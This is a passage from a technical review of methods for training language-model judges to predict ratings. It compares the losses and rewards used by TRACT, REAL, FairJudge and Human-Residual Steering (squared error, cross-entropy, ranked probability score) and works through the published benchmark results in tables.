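RAFT on its own doesn't teach a judge to reason in writing. Chiang and colleagues gave TRACT a loss with two parts, where $x$ is the prompt with the answer to be rated and $s$ is the reasoning:

$$\lambda\left(\hat{y}(x, s) - y\right)^2 - \log p(s, y \mid x)$$

The second part is ordinary cross-entropy on the reasoning and the score. Squared error constrains only the mean of the predicted distribution, as the section on numerical prediction explained, so the cross-entropy on the score is there to reward accurate probabilities across the whole distribution. In most experiments $\lambda$ was 1.

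The judge needs to be trained with cross-entropy and squared error at the same time. When Chiang and colleagues trained first with cross-entropy and then with squared error alone, the judge lost the ability to finish its reasoning properly. It sometimes wrote at great length and often left out the phrase that introduces the score, so there was no clear place to read the rating from.

Training has two stages:

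1. Fine-tune a base model on the Feedback Collection, with GPT-4's reasoning and scores. Use this first judge to write new reasoning for every training answer, throw away the scores it gives, and attach the original scores to the new reasoning.
2. Go back to the base model and fine-tune it with the same loss on the new data.

The second stage is necessary because a judge in use has to rely on its own reasoning. Chiang and colleagues found that, on the training answers, the first judge's scores had a root mean squared error of 0.12 when it read GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when it read its own. They attribute the gap to a difference between the two kinds of reasoning. The way Kim and colleagues built the data suggests a more specific cause. GPT-4 had the score when it wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning reveals the score, and the first judge could learn to copy that score without assessing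 the answer.

In the second stage, the final judge is trained on reasoning written by the first judge, which had not been told the score. Some of this reasoning points to the wrong score, so the final judge can learn how far to trust it. The final judge had an error of 0.45 both on the reasoning it was trained on and on reasoning it wrote itself. The first judge's reasoning was not much worse than GPT-4's. When GPT-4 graded 200 examples of each from 1 to 5, the first judge's reasoning averaged 4.50 and GPT-4's averaged 4.78.

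### What the squared error contributes to TRACT

Chiang and colleagues tested their judges on four sets of answers. Feedback Bench has 1,000 answers that GPT-4 generated in the same way as the training data, but with new instructions and rubrics. FLASK has 2,000 answers from four older chatbots, and Vicuna Bench and MT Bench have 320 each. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over the four sets for judges based on Mistral-7B, using either their written or expected scores.

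| Reasoning in the training data | Training loss | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Written | 0.488 |
| None | Squared error (RAFT) | Expected | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Written | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Both | Expected | 0.556 |
| Self-generated | Cross-entropy | Written | 0.521 |
| Self-generated | Cross-entropy | Expected | 0.617 |
| Self-generated | Both (TRACT) | Expected | 0.650 |

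The last three rows separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using the expected score instead of the written one. With no change to training, this switch raised the correlation by 0.096. Adding squared error to the training raised it by a further 0.033. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the switch, which takes almost no extra compute. The written scores were sampled at a temperature of 1, which adds noise that the expected score removes, so this comparison favours the expected score more than a comparison with the most probable rating would.

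RAFT's large lead over plain cross-entropy, in the first two rows, is harder to interpret because both the loss and the way the score is computed changed. Chiang and colleagues don't report results for a judge trained with cross-entropy alone, without reasoning, and evaluated using its expected score.

Adding reasoning raised RAFT's correlation by only 0.027, and only when the judge learned from its own reasoning. With GPT-4's reasoning, the combined loss did worse than RAFT without reasoning. Starting the second stage of training from the first judge instead of the base model reduced the correlation to 0.515. Sampling more lines of reasoning and averaging their scores barely changed TRACT's results, although it helped the judges that relied on written scores.

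TRACT also beat Prometheus-2-7B, which has the same base model. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) made that judge by averaging the weights of two others, one trained to score single answers and one to choose between two. Prometheus-2-7B reached 0.591 when limited, like TRACT, to one line of reasoning per answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, TRACT led ordinary training with reasoning by about 0.10, much the same as on Mistral.

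### REAL's reward and its two gradient terms

TRACT's second stage treats every line of reasoning as equally good, even if it leads to a poor score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, let the judge write many lines of reasoning for the same answer and used reinforcement learning to favour the ones that led to better distributions. The reward for reasoning $c$ is

$$R(x, c) = -\left(\hat{y}(x,c) - y\right)^2 + \lambda \log p(y \mid x, c)$$

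which is TRACT's loss on the score with the sign reversed, except that $\lambda$ now multiplies the log-likelihood term. Here the judge is the model that learns to earn the reward, and the reward comes from a known label.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside the model. REAL's reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, so changing the judge's weights has two effects on the average reward. It changes which reasoning the judge writes, and it changes the distribution the judge gives after each piece of reasoning. Applying the product rule to the average reward gives one term for each, with $\pi(c \mid x)$ for the probability that the judge writes $c$:

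$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,c)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) \;+\; \nabla R(x,c)\,\big]$$

The first term makes lines of reasoning with a high reward more likely. The second corrects the final score by ordinary backpropagation, with the reasoning held fixed. TRACT's training of the score corresponds to the second term alone.

In practice, the judge writes 16 separate chains of reasoning for each answer. The algorithm compares each chain's reward with the average of the other 15, scales the differences and limits them to between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also give the second term a weight, $\beta$, of 0.01, although the formula implies a weight of 1.

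In a made-up example with a label of 4, the judge's most probable rating is 4 after each of three lines of reasoning.

| Distribution over 1 to 5 | Exact-match reward | Squared-error reward on most probable rating | REAL reward | Compared with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, .02, .96, .02) | 1 | 0 | −0.04 | +0.95 |
| (0, 0, .10, .60, .30) | 1 | 0 | −0.55 | +0.19 |
| (0, .25, .30, .45, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1.44 | −1.14 |

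The first two rewards are the same for every line, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model learns nothing from them. REAL's reward makes the first line more likely and the third less likely.

### Squared error and Pearson correlation

Papers on judges usually report correlations, but a correlation is computed over a whole set of scores, so it can't serve as the reward for one answer. Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma that justifies using squared error instead.

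Let $\mu$ be the average label for a given answer and line of reasoning. The label differs from $\mu$ only by noise that averages zero, so the judge's score can vary together with the label only by varying together with $\mu$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, y) = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, \mu) \times \frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_y}$$

where $\sigma_\mu$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of $\mu$ and of the labels. The judge has no influence on the second factor. The first can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if $\hat{y} = a\mu + b$ for some positive $a$. The expected squared error is lowest at $\hat{y} = \mu$, which is the case with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The score that minimises squared error therefore also maximises the Pearson correlation.

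The second factor, $\sigma_\mu / \sigma_y$, is also the highest correlation any judge can have with single ratings. If 36% of the variance in the labels comes from raters disagreeing about the same answer, that maximum is 0.80.

The lemma assumes that the labels, the scores and $\mu$ all vary, since otherwise the correlation is undefined. It also assumes that once the prompt and answer are known, the reasoning gives no further information about the label. This is true of reasoning that a judge writes without seeing the label, but it was not true of GPT-4's feedback in the training data. Oddly, the assumption implies that $\mu$ doesn't depend on the reasoning, so an ideal judge would give the same score whatever it had written. Reasoning can help only because real judges can't work out $\mu$ directly. The proof doesn't need this assumption, as Zhang and colleagues note at the covariance step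 of their derivation.

A more serious limit is that the lemma describes only the perfect score. Suppose three answers have labels of 2, 3 and 4. A judge that scores them 1, 2 and 3 has a mean squared error of 1 and a correlation of 1. A judge that scores them 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 has a lower mean squared error, 0.25, but also a lower correlation, 0.87. Reducing the squared error of an imperfect judge can therefore lower its correlation, and something like this happened in REAL's experiments. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the root mean squared error from 0.968 to 0.935, while the average Pearson correlation fell from 67.9 to 66.7 (times 100, as in the rest of this section). The lemma also doesn't cover rank correlations such as Spearman's.

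### Exact match against distance

Zhang and colleagues trained on the Feedback Collection and used the same four tests as TRACT. For Mistral-7B they started from a TRACT judge and compared several rewards. All the judges in the table gave expected scores.

| Training after TRACT | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 52.1 | 63.2 |
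| Exact-match reward | 93.7 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Squared error of the most probable rating | | | | | 63.4 |
| Log-likelihood reward (JEPO) | 92.5 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 55.7 | 66.3 |
| REAL without log-likelihood | | | | | 66.0 |
| REAL | 93.2 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

(The four JEPO scores average 66.1, slightly less than the 66.3 that Zhang and colleagues report.)

The third row uses the simplest distance-sensitive reward, which is minus the squared distance between the label and the judge's most probable rating. A near miss is therefore penalized less than a far one, yet the judge did no better than with an exact-match reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tied rewards. Their starting judge was already good, so many lines of reasoning led to the correct rating and received the same reward, however confident the judge was.

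Ties among correct ratings are only part of the reason. A distance-based reward could also barely distinguish among the wrong ratings. If every miss is by one step, the squared-error reward is 0 for a correct rating and −1 for a wrong one. This is the exact-match reward minus 1, and the algorithm removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. Larger misses were probably rare. The final TRACT judge in Chiang and colleagues' experiments had a root mean squared error of 0.45 on the training answers, so at most about 5% of its scores were off by two points or more.

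REAL's reward avoids both problems because it uses the whole distribution, but this advantage doesn't depend on distance. JEPO, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues re-implemented, rewards reasoning by the log of the probability that the judge then gives to the correct rating. The reward doesn't depend on how the judge spreads the remaining probability over the other ratings. JEPO still achieved about two thirds of REAL's improvement over TRACT, and did as well as REAL's squared-error term alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from rewarding probabilities instead of a single rating, and a smaller part from distance.

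How much distance adds is uncertain. JEPO uses a different approximation for its gradient, so it is not quite REAL with the squared error removed. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the log-likelihood term, and the results hardly changed once it was present:

| Weight on log-likelihood ($\lambda$) | Average Pearson correlation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 1.027 |
| 1 | 67.9 | 0.968 |
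| 5 | 68.1 | 0.955 |
| 10 | 68.1 | 0.928 |

When the weight on the nominal log-likelihood term rises from 1 to 10 relative to the squared-error term, the correlation does not fall and the squared error gets smaller. Either a small weight on distance is enough to produce the difference from JEPO, or that difference has another cause. A run in the same code with only the log-likelihood term would settle which.

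The differences are also small for tests of this size. With 320 answers, a correlation of 0.60 has a standard error of about 3.6 points on this scale, although comparing two judges on the same answers is more precise. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no spread across training runs. REAL's lead of 1.6 points over JEPO could be due to chance. Its lead over exact match is more convincing because it recurred with another model, Qwen3-8B, with which REAL averaged 67.0, exact match 63.2 and TRACT 63.1.

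Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps show where REAL's gain comes from. The judge wrote eight lines of reasoning per answer, and the researchers chose training answers by how many of the eight led to the correct rating. Using only answers with a mixture of right and wrong ratings gave an average correlation of 67.2. Adding answers with eight correct ratings, which provide a training signal under REAL but not under exact match, lowered it to 65.6. Ranking lines of reasoning when all eight ratings are correct therefore can't be the main source of REAL's advantage. The advantage probably comes from the mixed groups, where exact match only separates right ratings from wrong ones, while REAL also ranks the lines of reasoning within each set.

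In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the correction of the final score. The correlation was 67.9 at their chosen weight of 0.01 and 67.3 without the correction. They describe the combination of the two gradient terms as the key ingredient, but a difference of only 0.6 suggests that the term crediting the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The number of lines of reasoning matters more than the correction. With four per answer instead of 16, the average correlation was 63.7, hardly better than TRACT.

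On Feedback Bench, the test most like the training data, REAL did slightly worse than TRACT, at 93.2 against 93.9. With Qwen3-8B the gap was larger, at 92.0 against 94.9. Both judges score close to the maximum on this test, and the gains of 5 to 7 points on the other three tests matter more to a developer who wants to rate answers from real chatbots.

Some of the paper's largest gains come from weaker comparisons. On Qwen3-32B, REAL averaged 71.0 against 62.6 for a judge labelled RAFT. The label is misleading because Zhang and colleagues' version of RAFT includes reasoning from the training data. On Mistral, that version's results are identical to those of Chiang and colleagues' judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning, which averaged 55.6, while RAFT without reasoning averaged 62.3. Zhang and colleagues ran neither TRACT nor exact match on the 32B model, so its results don't show what the reward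 contributed. On FLASK, the 32B model's Spearman correlation was higher before fine-tuning (60.4) than after training with REAL (58.6).

### Whose scores are the targets?

Zhang and colleagues say REAL's correlations show closer alignment with human judgment, but most of the target scores came from GPT-4 or other commercial models.

| Data | Use | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Collection | Training | GPT-4, which wrote each answer to fit a score |
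| Feedback Bench | Test | GPT-4, in the same way |
| Vicuna Bench | Test | Commercial models |
| MT Bench | Test | Commercial models |
| FLASK | Test | Commercial models and people, separately |

The last three rows follow the list in *Prometheus 2*. FLASK is the only one of the four tests with human scores, and *REAL* doesn't make clear whether it used those or GPT-4's. It says only that the targets for its continuous-valued tests are averages of ratings from people or GPT-4. It probably used GPT-4's scores, because Kim and colleagues measured correlation with GPT-4 on all four tests in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues put results for the original Prometheus judges in the same table as their own.

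The source of the scores can change which judge looks better. In their 2024 tests on FLASK, Kim and colleagues reported correlations with each source:

| Judge | With GPT-4 | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-13B | 0.462 | 0.449 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| GPT-4 | | 0.679 |

Prometheus-13B beats Auto-J, another open judge, when GPT-4 sets the target scores, but loses to it when people do. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of only 0.679 with people's scores, so a judge can move closer to GPT-4 by copying its mistakes. The results for TRACT and REAL are therefore good evidence that these methods imitate GPT-4's scores better, but weak evidence about agreement with people.

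*REAL* does contain a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict the difference between the scores of two answers, and then used the sign of its prediction to choose the better answer. They tested it on three sets for which *Prometheus 2* lists people as the judges. REAL chose correctly more often than TRACT on all three, but only by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points:

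| Test | TRACT | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| MT-Bench human judgments | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Auto-J | 79.2% | 79.7% |

HHH Alignment has 221 pairs, so the gain there is about three pairs. Choosing between two answers is also a weak test of whether the judge's errors on a 1 to 5 scale got smaller.

Agreement remained low even with newer commercial judges. The Mistral REAL judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 81 to 98 of 750 items from ArenaHard 2.0, a set of difficult prompts, depending on which model had written the answers. TRACT agreed on 56 to 85.

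Each answer in the Feedback Collection has one score, fixed before GPT-4 wrote the answer, so the data contain no disagreement between raters for a judge to learn. Training on such data favors certain predictions, and these experiments can't show whether a judge trained this way would reproduce the spread of ratings that people give.

### Linear and exponential rewards

A reward can depend on distance only if the labels are graded. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, with labels that showed only which answer was better. One version scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. It therefore receives the same reward for scoring the better answer 6 and the other 5 as for scoring them 10 and 0. Zhang and colleagues criticise *J1* for ignoring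 the order of the ratings, but its labels contained no target score from which to measure a distance.

Two judges from 2026 did learn from graded labels, with rewards that differ from REAL's in both shape and what they measure. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, reward a written score by 2 minus its distance from the label, but never less than 0. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts*, use an exponential reward for a judge that listens to Mandarin audiobooks and rates from 0 to 5 how well the delivery suits the story:

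$$e^{-\lvert \hat{s} - s \rvert} + e^{-\lvert b(\hat{s}) - b(s) \rvert}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the human one, and $b$ rounds down to a whole number. If both scores are whole numbers, the rewards compare as follows:

| Size of the miss | Minus squared error | FairJudge | Speech judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.10 |
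| 4 | −16 | 0 | 0.04 |

Squared error rewards the judge most for avoiding the largest misses. The other two rewards are closer to exact match with some credit for a near miss. They mainly reward getting within about one step of the label, and FairJudge's gives the same score for a miss of two as for a miss of four.

The difference matters when raters disagree. For the raters split 40/60 between 2 and 4, squared error again favours a score of 3, but the other two rewards favour 4. None of the three encourages the judge to express the disagreement, because each scores a single written number.

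Because the speech judge's second term rounds scores down, it can also cause a larger error to get a larger reward. If the human score is 3, a rating of 2.9 gets 0.90 from the first term but only 0.37 from the second, which rounds it down to 2. A rating of 3.9 gets 0.41 from the first term and 1.00 from the second, which rounds it down to 3. The total reward is 1.27 for an error of 0.1 and 1.41 for an error of 0.9.

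Neither paper isolates the effect of distance. FairJudge uses its linear reward for only one of three kinds of training task, where the judge gives a score without reasoning, and uses exact match for the other two. When Yang and colleagues removed the whole reinforcement-learning stage, agreement with human choices on the PandaLM test fell from 76.83% to 74.50%. This change can't be attributed to the linear reward, because that stage also trained the judge to make its scores consistent with its direct comparisons, and the test only involves choosing the better answer or declaring a tie.

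The speech experiment has the advantage of human ratings for both training and testing. Eighteen graduate students, all native Mandarin speakers, annotated 16.1 hours of recordings, and Wang and colleagues kept 1.45 of those hours for the test. They then compared three versions of the judge with and without reinforcement learning. They counted a score as accurate if it was within one point of the human score.

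| Version of the judge | Correlation: off | Correlation: on | Accuracy: off | Accuracy: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 0.61 | 0.65 | 64.11% | 66.86% |
| Written reasoning | 0.41 | 0.47 | 50.17% | 54.44% |
| Written reasoning, with more attention to the audio | 0.64 | 0.72 | 67.33% | 70.80% |

Reinforcement learning improved results every time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its use of distance, but they did not train a version with an exact-match reward. *REAL* is the only one of these papers to make that comparison, and in its experiments a distance-based reward on a single score did no better than exact match. Distance may have mattered more on the speech scale, where scores can be off by fractions of a point, than on Mistral's whole-number ratings.

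## Ranked probability score against cross-entropy in four judges

The judges in the previous section learned mainly from a single GPT-4 score for each answer. Human-Residual Steering (HRS), a method from October 2026, trains a judge on several people's separate ratings of each answer. The work on HRS also contains the most direct comparison so far of an ordinal and a nominal loss for AI judges. Lyu and colleagues trained each of four judges twice, once with the ranked probability score (RPS) and once with cross-entropy, using the same human ratings, architecture and training procedure.

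### Correcting one layer of a frozen judge

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, called blocks. After each block every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next block takes as input. HRS leaves all the judge's weights frozen and adds a correction to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, after one block only:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_r v_r)$$

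Here $h$ is the original hidden state. The directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the same for every answer, while the amounts $a_1, \dots, a_r$ differ from answer to answer. Most benchmarks used eight directions. The method has four steps:

1. The frozen judge reads a prompt in which a letter stands for each point of the scale, so every rating is a single token. HRS records the judge's original logits for the ratings and the hidden state after the chosen block, usually the 22nd of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge.
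2. A linear function turns the hidden state and the logits into the amounts.
3. HRS adds the correction. The remaining blocks process the new hidden state and produce new logits, which give the corrected rating distribution.
4. During training, the loss compares this distribution with the human ratings. The gradient passes back through the frozen blocks but changes only the directions and the linear function, at most 115,000 numbers. Lyu and colleagues choose the scale $\alpha$ afterwards, on separate validation answers.

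A method that adjusts only the finished probabilities must treat two answers with the same logits alike, but HRS can treat them differently because it also uses the hidden state.

To find out how much a change to one layer could achieve, Lyu and colleagues calculated the correction that would match each test answer's own human ratings. These corrections reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance between the main judge's ratings and people's from 0.565 to 0.179, averaged over 14 benchmarks. HRS, which has to predict the correction without seeing those ratings, reduced the distance to 0.352, a little over half of that improvement. HRS takes its starting directions from corrections calculated in the same way for the training answers only, but random ones did just as well in a test on one benchmark.

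The correction can make a good distribution worse. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, Lyu and colleagues looked at the quarter of answers on which the untrained judge had the lowest RPS. The trained methods they tested, including HRS, did worse than the untrained judge on 71% to 84% of these answers. Some of that is regression to the mean, since with only three or four raters per answer, the untrained judge will have matched some of the ratings by chance.

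### Eleven benchmarks from five datasets

Eleven of the 14 benchmarks have ordinal ratings:

| Dataset | What people rated | Points on the scale | Training answers | Test answers | Raters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of news summaries | 5 | 960 | 320 | 3 |
| Topical-Chat | Overall quality, naturalness, use of context and engagingness of chat replies | 5 for overall quality, 3 for the others | 216 | 72 | 3 |
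| FLASK | Particular skills shown in chatbot answers | 5 | 1,195 | 402 | 3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 5 | 14,190 | 4,732 | 3.4 on average |
| HelpSteer3 | Which of two coding answers is better, and by how much | 6 | 5,336 | 1,761 | 3 |

Eight of the eleven benchmarks come from two small datasets. The four SummEval benchmarks use the same 1,600 summaries, and the four Topical-Chat benchmarks use the same 360 replies.

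Lyu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds and averaged the results. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B once each. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on nine benchmarks and the other three models on all eleven, which gives 42 comparisons between the two losses.

### Thirty-nine wins in 42 comparisons

The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the raters' on the test answers, so lower is better. CE stands for cross-entropy.

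| Benchmark | Qwen 7B: RPS | Qwen 7B: CE | Llama: RPS | Llama: CE | Gemma: RPS | Gemma: CE | Qwen 14B: RPS | Qwen 14B: CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval coherence | .414 | .442 | .435 | .468 | .406 | .432 | .401 | .428 |
| SummEval consistency | .159 | .180 | .136 | .195 | .237 | .178 | .171 | .172 |
| SummEval fluency | .241 | .271 | .264 | .282 | .218 | .302 | .238 | .239 |
| SummEval relevance | .383 | .398 | .392 | .400 | .377 | .391 | .378 | .395 |
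| Topical-Chat overall | .440 | .457 | .464 | .476 | .433 | .459 | .465 | .459 |
| Topical-Chat naturalness | .379 | .381 | .387 | .399 | .325 | .359 | .340 | .340 |
| Topical-Chat context | .349 | .374 | .373 | .383 | .339 | .385 | .359 | .383 |
| Topical-Chat engagingness | .321 | .359 | .376 | .389 | .320 | .353 | .312 | .369 |
| FLASK | .410 | .426 | .392 | .427 | .404 | .405 | .401 | .427 |
| HelpSteer2 | .432 | .440 | .435 | .449 | .426 | .441 | | |
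| HelpSteer3 | .546 | .548 | .580 | .571 | .552 | .556 | | |
| Mean | .370 | .389 | .385 | .403 | .367 | .387 | .341 | .357 |

RPS training gave a lower distance than cross-entropy in 39 of the 42 comparisons, and 30 of those differences were statistically significant. Cross-entropy gave the lower distance in the other three, and two of those differences were significant (Llama on HelpSteer3 and Gemma on SummEval consistency).

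To test significance, Lyu and colleagues resampled the test prompts at least 1,000 times and checked whether the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. This accounts for variation from the choice of test answers but not from training, which matters for the three judges they trained only once. On SummEval consistency, the main judge's distance had a standard deviation of 0.033 across its three runs, larger than the 0.021 gap between the two losses.

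The advantage of RPS training nearly disappears when the judge is measured by RPS itself. Lyu and colleagues report this for the main judge, whose distribution they scored against each person's rating. RPS training did better on eight benchmarks and cross-entropy on three, but RPS training improved the mean score by only 0.002. The difference was significant on four benchmarks. RPS training did better on SummEval coherence and HelpSteer2, and cross-entropy did better on Topical-Chat overall quality and HelpSteer3.

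The main judge's average results over the eleven benchmarks show how much the loss mattered compared with the rest of the method. Dirichlet calibration, the strongest competing method that adjusts only the final probabilities, is trained on the same ratings with a log loss.

| Version of the main judge | Jensen-Shannon distance | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.592 | 0.995 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.397 | 0.480 |
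| Steering with cross-entropy | 0.389 | 0.456 |
| Steering with RPS | 0.370 | 0.454 |

Steering with cross-entropy achieves 92% of the full reduction in Jensen-Shannon distance and over 99% of the reduction in RPS. The choice of loss matters more to the claim that steering beats Dirichlet calibration. If steering also uses cross-entropy, its lead shrinks by about 70% in Jensen-Shannon distance but hardly at all in RPS.

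### Why the gain appears on a measure that ignores order

It is odd that a loss built around distance helps more on a measure that ignores distance than on its own. One possible reason is that the Jensen-Shannon distance behaves strangely when there are only three raters. If all three agree, it depends only on how much probability the judge failed to put on their rating, and it rises steeply from zero:

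| Probability the judge put elsewhere | Jensen-Shannon distance | RPS, if all of it is one step away |
|---|---|---|
| .01 | 0.059 | 0.0001 |
| .05 | 0.133 | 0.0025 |
| .10 | 0.190 | 0.0100 |
| .20 | 0.274 | 0.0400 |

Reducing the stray probability from .10 to .05 lowers the Jensen-Shannon distance by 0.057 but the RPS by less than 0.01. A loss that leaves slightly less stray probability can therefore look much better on Jensen-Shannon distance and about the same on RPS.

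With so few raters, the Jensen-Shannon distance can also reward false certainty. Suppose 80% of people would give an answer a 5 and 20% would give it a 4, and three of them rate it. A judge that reports the 80/20 split has an expected distance of 0.219 from the three votes, while a judge that is certain of 5 has an expected distance of 0.200. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) adopted this measure for data with 100 votes per example, where the vote shares are much closer to the true ones than they are with three votes.

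Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about the Wasserstein distance in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, their entry in a competition on predicting disagreement. The competition uses this distance for rating scales (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). One of the datasets they used has four ratings per item on an 11-point scale, and they warn that scoring against such sparse votes may unfairly penalise smoother, more plausible predictions. The Wasserstein distance respects the order of the ratings, but it too can reward false certainty when votes are few, so it would not solve the problem here.

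Cross-entropy may leave more stray probability because it penalises overconfidence so heavily. In the forecasters' examples, an imperfect forecast that is too wide can get a better log score than one that is too narrow, even though the narrow one has the better CRPS. A judge that can't fit the ratings perfectly may therefore spread its probability more widely under cross-entropy. This is a guess, because Lyu and colleagues don't compare the spread of the two versions.

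#### Raw votes and smoothed votes

The two losses probably had different targets as well. The RPS compares the judge's prediction with each person's actual rating. Lyu and colleagues define their cross-entropy only against a smoothed histogram, which mixes the votes for an answer with the overall frequency of each rating in the training data, and they don't mention using another version for the ordinal comparison.

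Using a histogram instead of separate votes makes no difference in itself. If three people give 4, 4 and 5, the average cross-entropy over their votes is

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log p_4 - \tfrac{1}{3}\log p_5$$

which is also the cross-entropy against their shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) notes that drawing one vote at random in each pass through the data gives the same objective on average. Separate votes and vote shares both preserve disagreement, which a majority label throws away. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which these two simple approaches did better than more complex ways of learning from disagreement.

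Smoothing can bring one answer's histogram closer to what a larger group of raters would choose, but it also trains the judge to move every prediction towards the overall frequencies. It puts probability on ratings that none of the three raters gave, which the Jensen-Shannon distance penalises most, and the RPS version did not have this disadvantage.

#### The same pattern without any order

A further check by Lyu and colleagues suggests that order is not the whole explanation. Three of their benchmarks have nominal labels: ChaosNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), DynaSent (the sentiment of a sentence) and Scruples (who is in the wrong in an anecdote). For one run of the main judge, they replaced cross-entropy against the smoothed histogram with the Brier score against individual labels.

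| Benchmark | Raters per test item | Distance: cross-entropy | Distance: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | .200 | .196 |
| DynaSent | 5 | .292 | .267 |
| Scruples | 8 (median) | .345 | .341 |

The Jensen-Shannon distance fell on all three benchmarks, by 0.011 on average. That is more than half the gain from the RPS on the ordinal benchmarks, even though the labels here have no order. The Brier score improved only on DynaSent, so here too one measure improved clearly and the other improved little. The RPS is a sum of Brier scores, and both changes replaced a log loss on smoothed votes with a squared loss on raw votes. That replacement may explain much of the ordinal result.

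Three benchmarks and one run aren't enough to prove this. To isolate the effect of order, someone would have to train judges on the ordinal benchmarks with the Brier score and individual ratings, then compare them with the RPS judges. Training with cross-entropy on unsmoothed votes would show how much the smoothing hurts performance.

#### Small datasets and skewed ratings

Accounting for the order of the ratings could still help where ratings are scarce, because the judge can learn something about 4 from votes for 3 and 5. The table shows how much RPS training lowered the Jensen-Shannon distance on each dataset, averaged over that dataset's benchmarks.

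| Dataset | Training answers | Qwen 7B | Llama | Gemma | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 216 | .021 | .012 | .035 | .019 |
| SummEval | 960 | .024 | .030 | .016 | .012 |
| FLASK | 1,195 | .016 | .035 | .001 | .026 |
| HelpSteer3 | 5,336 | .002 | −.009 | .004 | |
| HelpSteer2 | 14,190 | .008 | .014 | .015 | |

The gains were at most 0.015 on the two largest datasets, and on HelpSteer3 they were close to zero or negative. HelpSteer3 may be a special case because raters who disagree about which answer is better give ratings on opposite halves of the scale, so neighbouring ratings are less informative about each other. The main judge's average gain is 0.014 if each dataset counts once and 0.019 if each benchmark does.

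Skewed ratings don't explain the gain. About 85% of the consistency and fluency ratings on SummEval are 5s, so a judge can do well by almost always predicting a 5. Gemma does better with cross-entropy on consistency, by 0.059, but better with the RPS on fluency, by 0.084. Leaving out both benchmarks barely changes the result for the main judge, whose mean distance on the other nine is 0.408 with the RPS and 0.425 with cross-entropy.

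In a study of offensive posts, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) also found only small differences between ordinal and nominal losses. They trained the same small network with each loss to predict the distribution of people's ratings of a post, then checked how well the predicted variance matched the actual variance. Their nominal loss was the KL divergence, and their ordinal losses included the Wasserstein distance.

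| Posts | Training posts | Rank correlation: KL | Rank correlation: Wasserstein | Squared error: KL | Squared error: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | about 18,000 | .372 | .393 | 0.251 | 0.227 |
| Hateful | about 3,000 | .445 | .454 | 0.206 | 0.216 |
| Toxic | about 53,000 | .298 | .307 | 1.061 | 1.179 |

The Wasserstein version was slightly better at ranking posts by disagreement on all three datasets, but its variance estimates were less accurate on two of them. The Wasserstein loss's bias towards certainty could explain the less accurate estimates, since these datasets average only about 4 to 11 raters per post.

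### A nominal loss with far more trainable weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, later published as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, had already trained judges to match the distribution of human ratings. Their loss ignores the order of the ratings. In their preferred setting, 80% of the weight is on the KL divergence from the raters' histogram to the judge's distribution, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. The other 20% is on cross-entropy for the most common rating, which they added to stabilise training.

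The second part of the combined loss makes the judge slightly overconfident. With votes of 4, 4 and 5, the loss is lowest when the judge gives 4 a probability of .73, although only .67 of the raters chose it.

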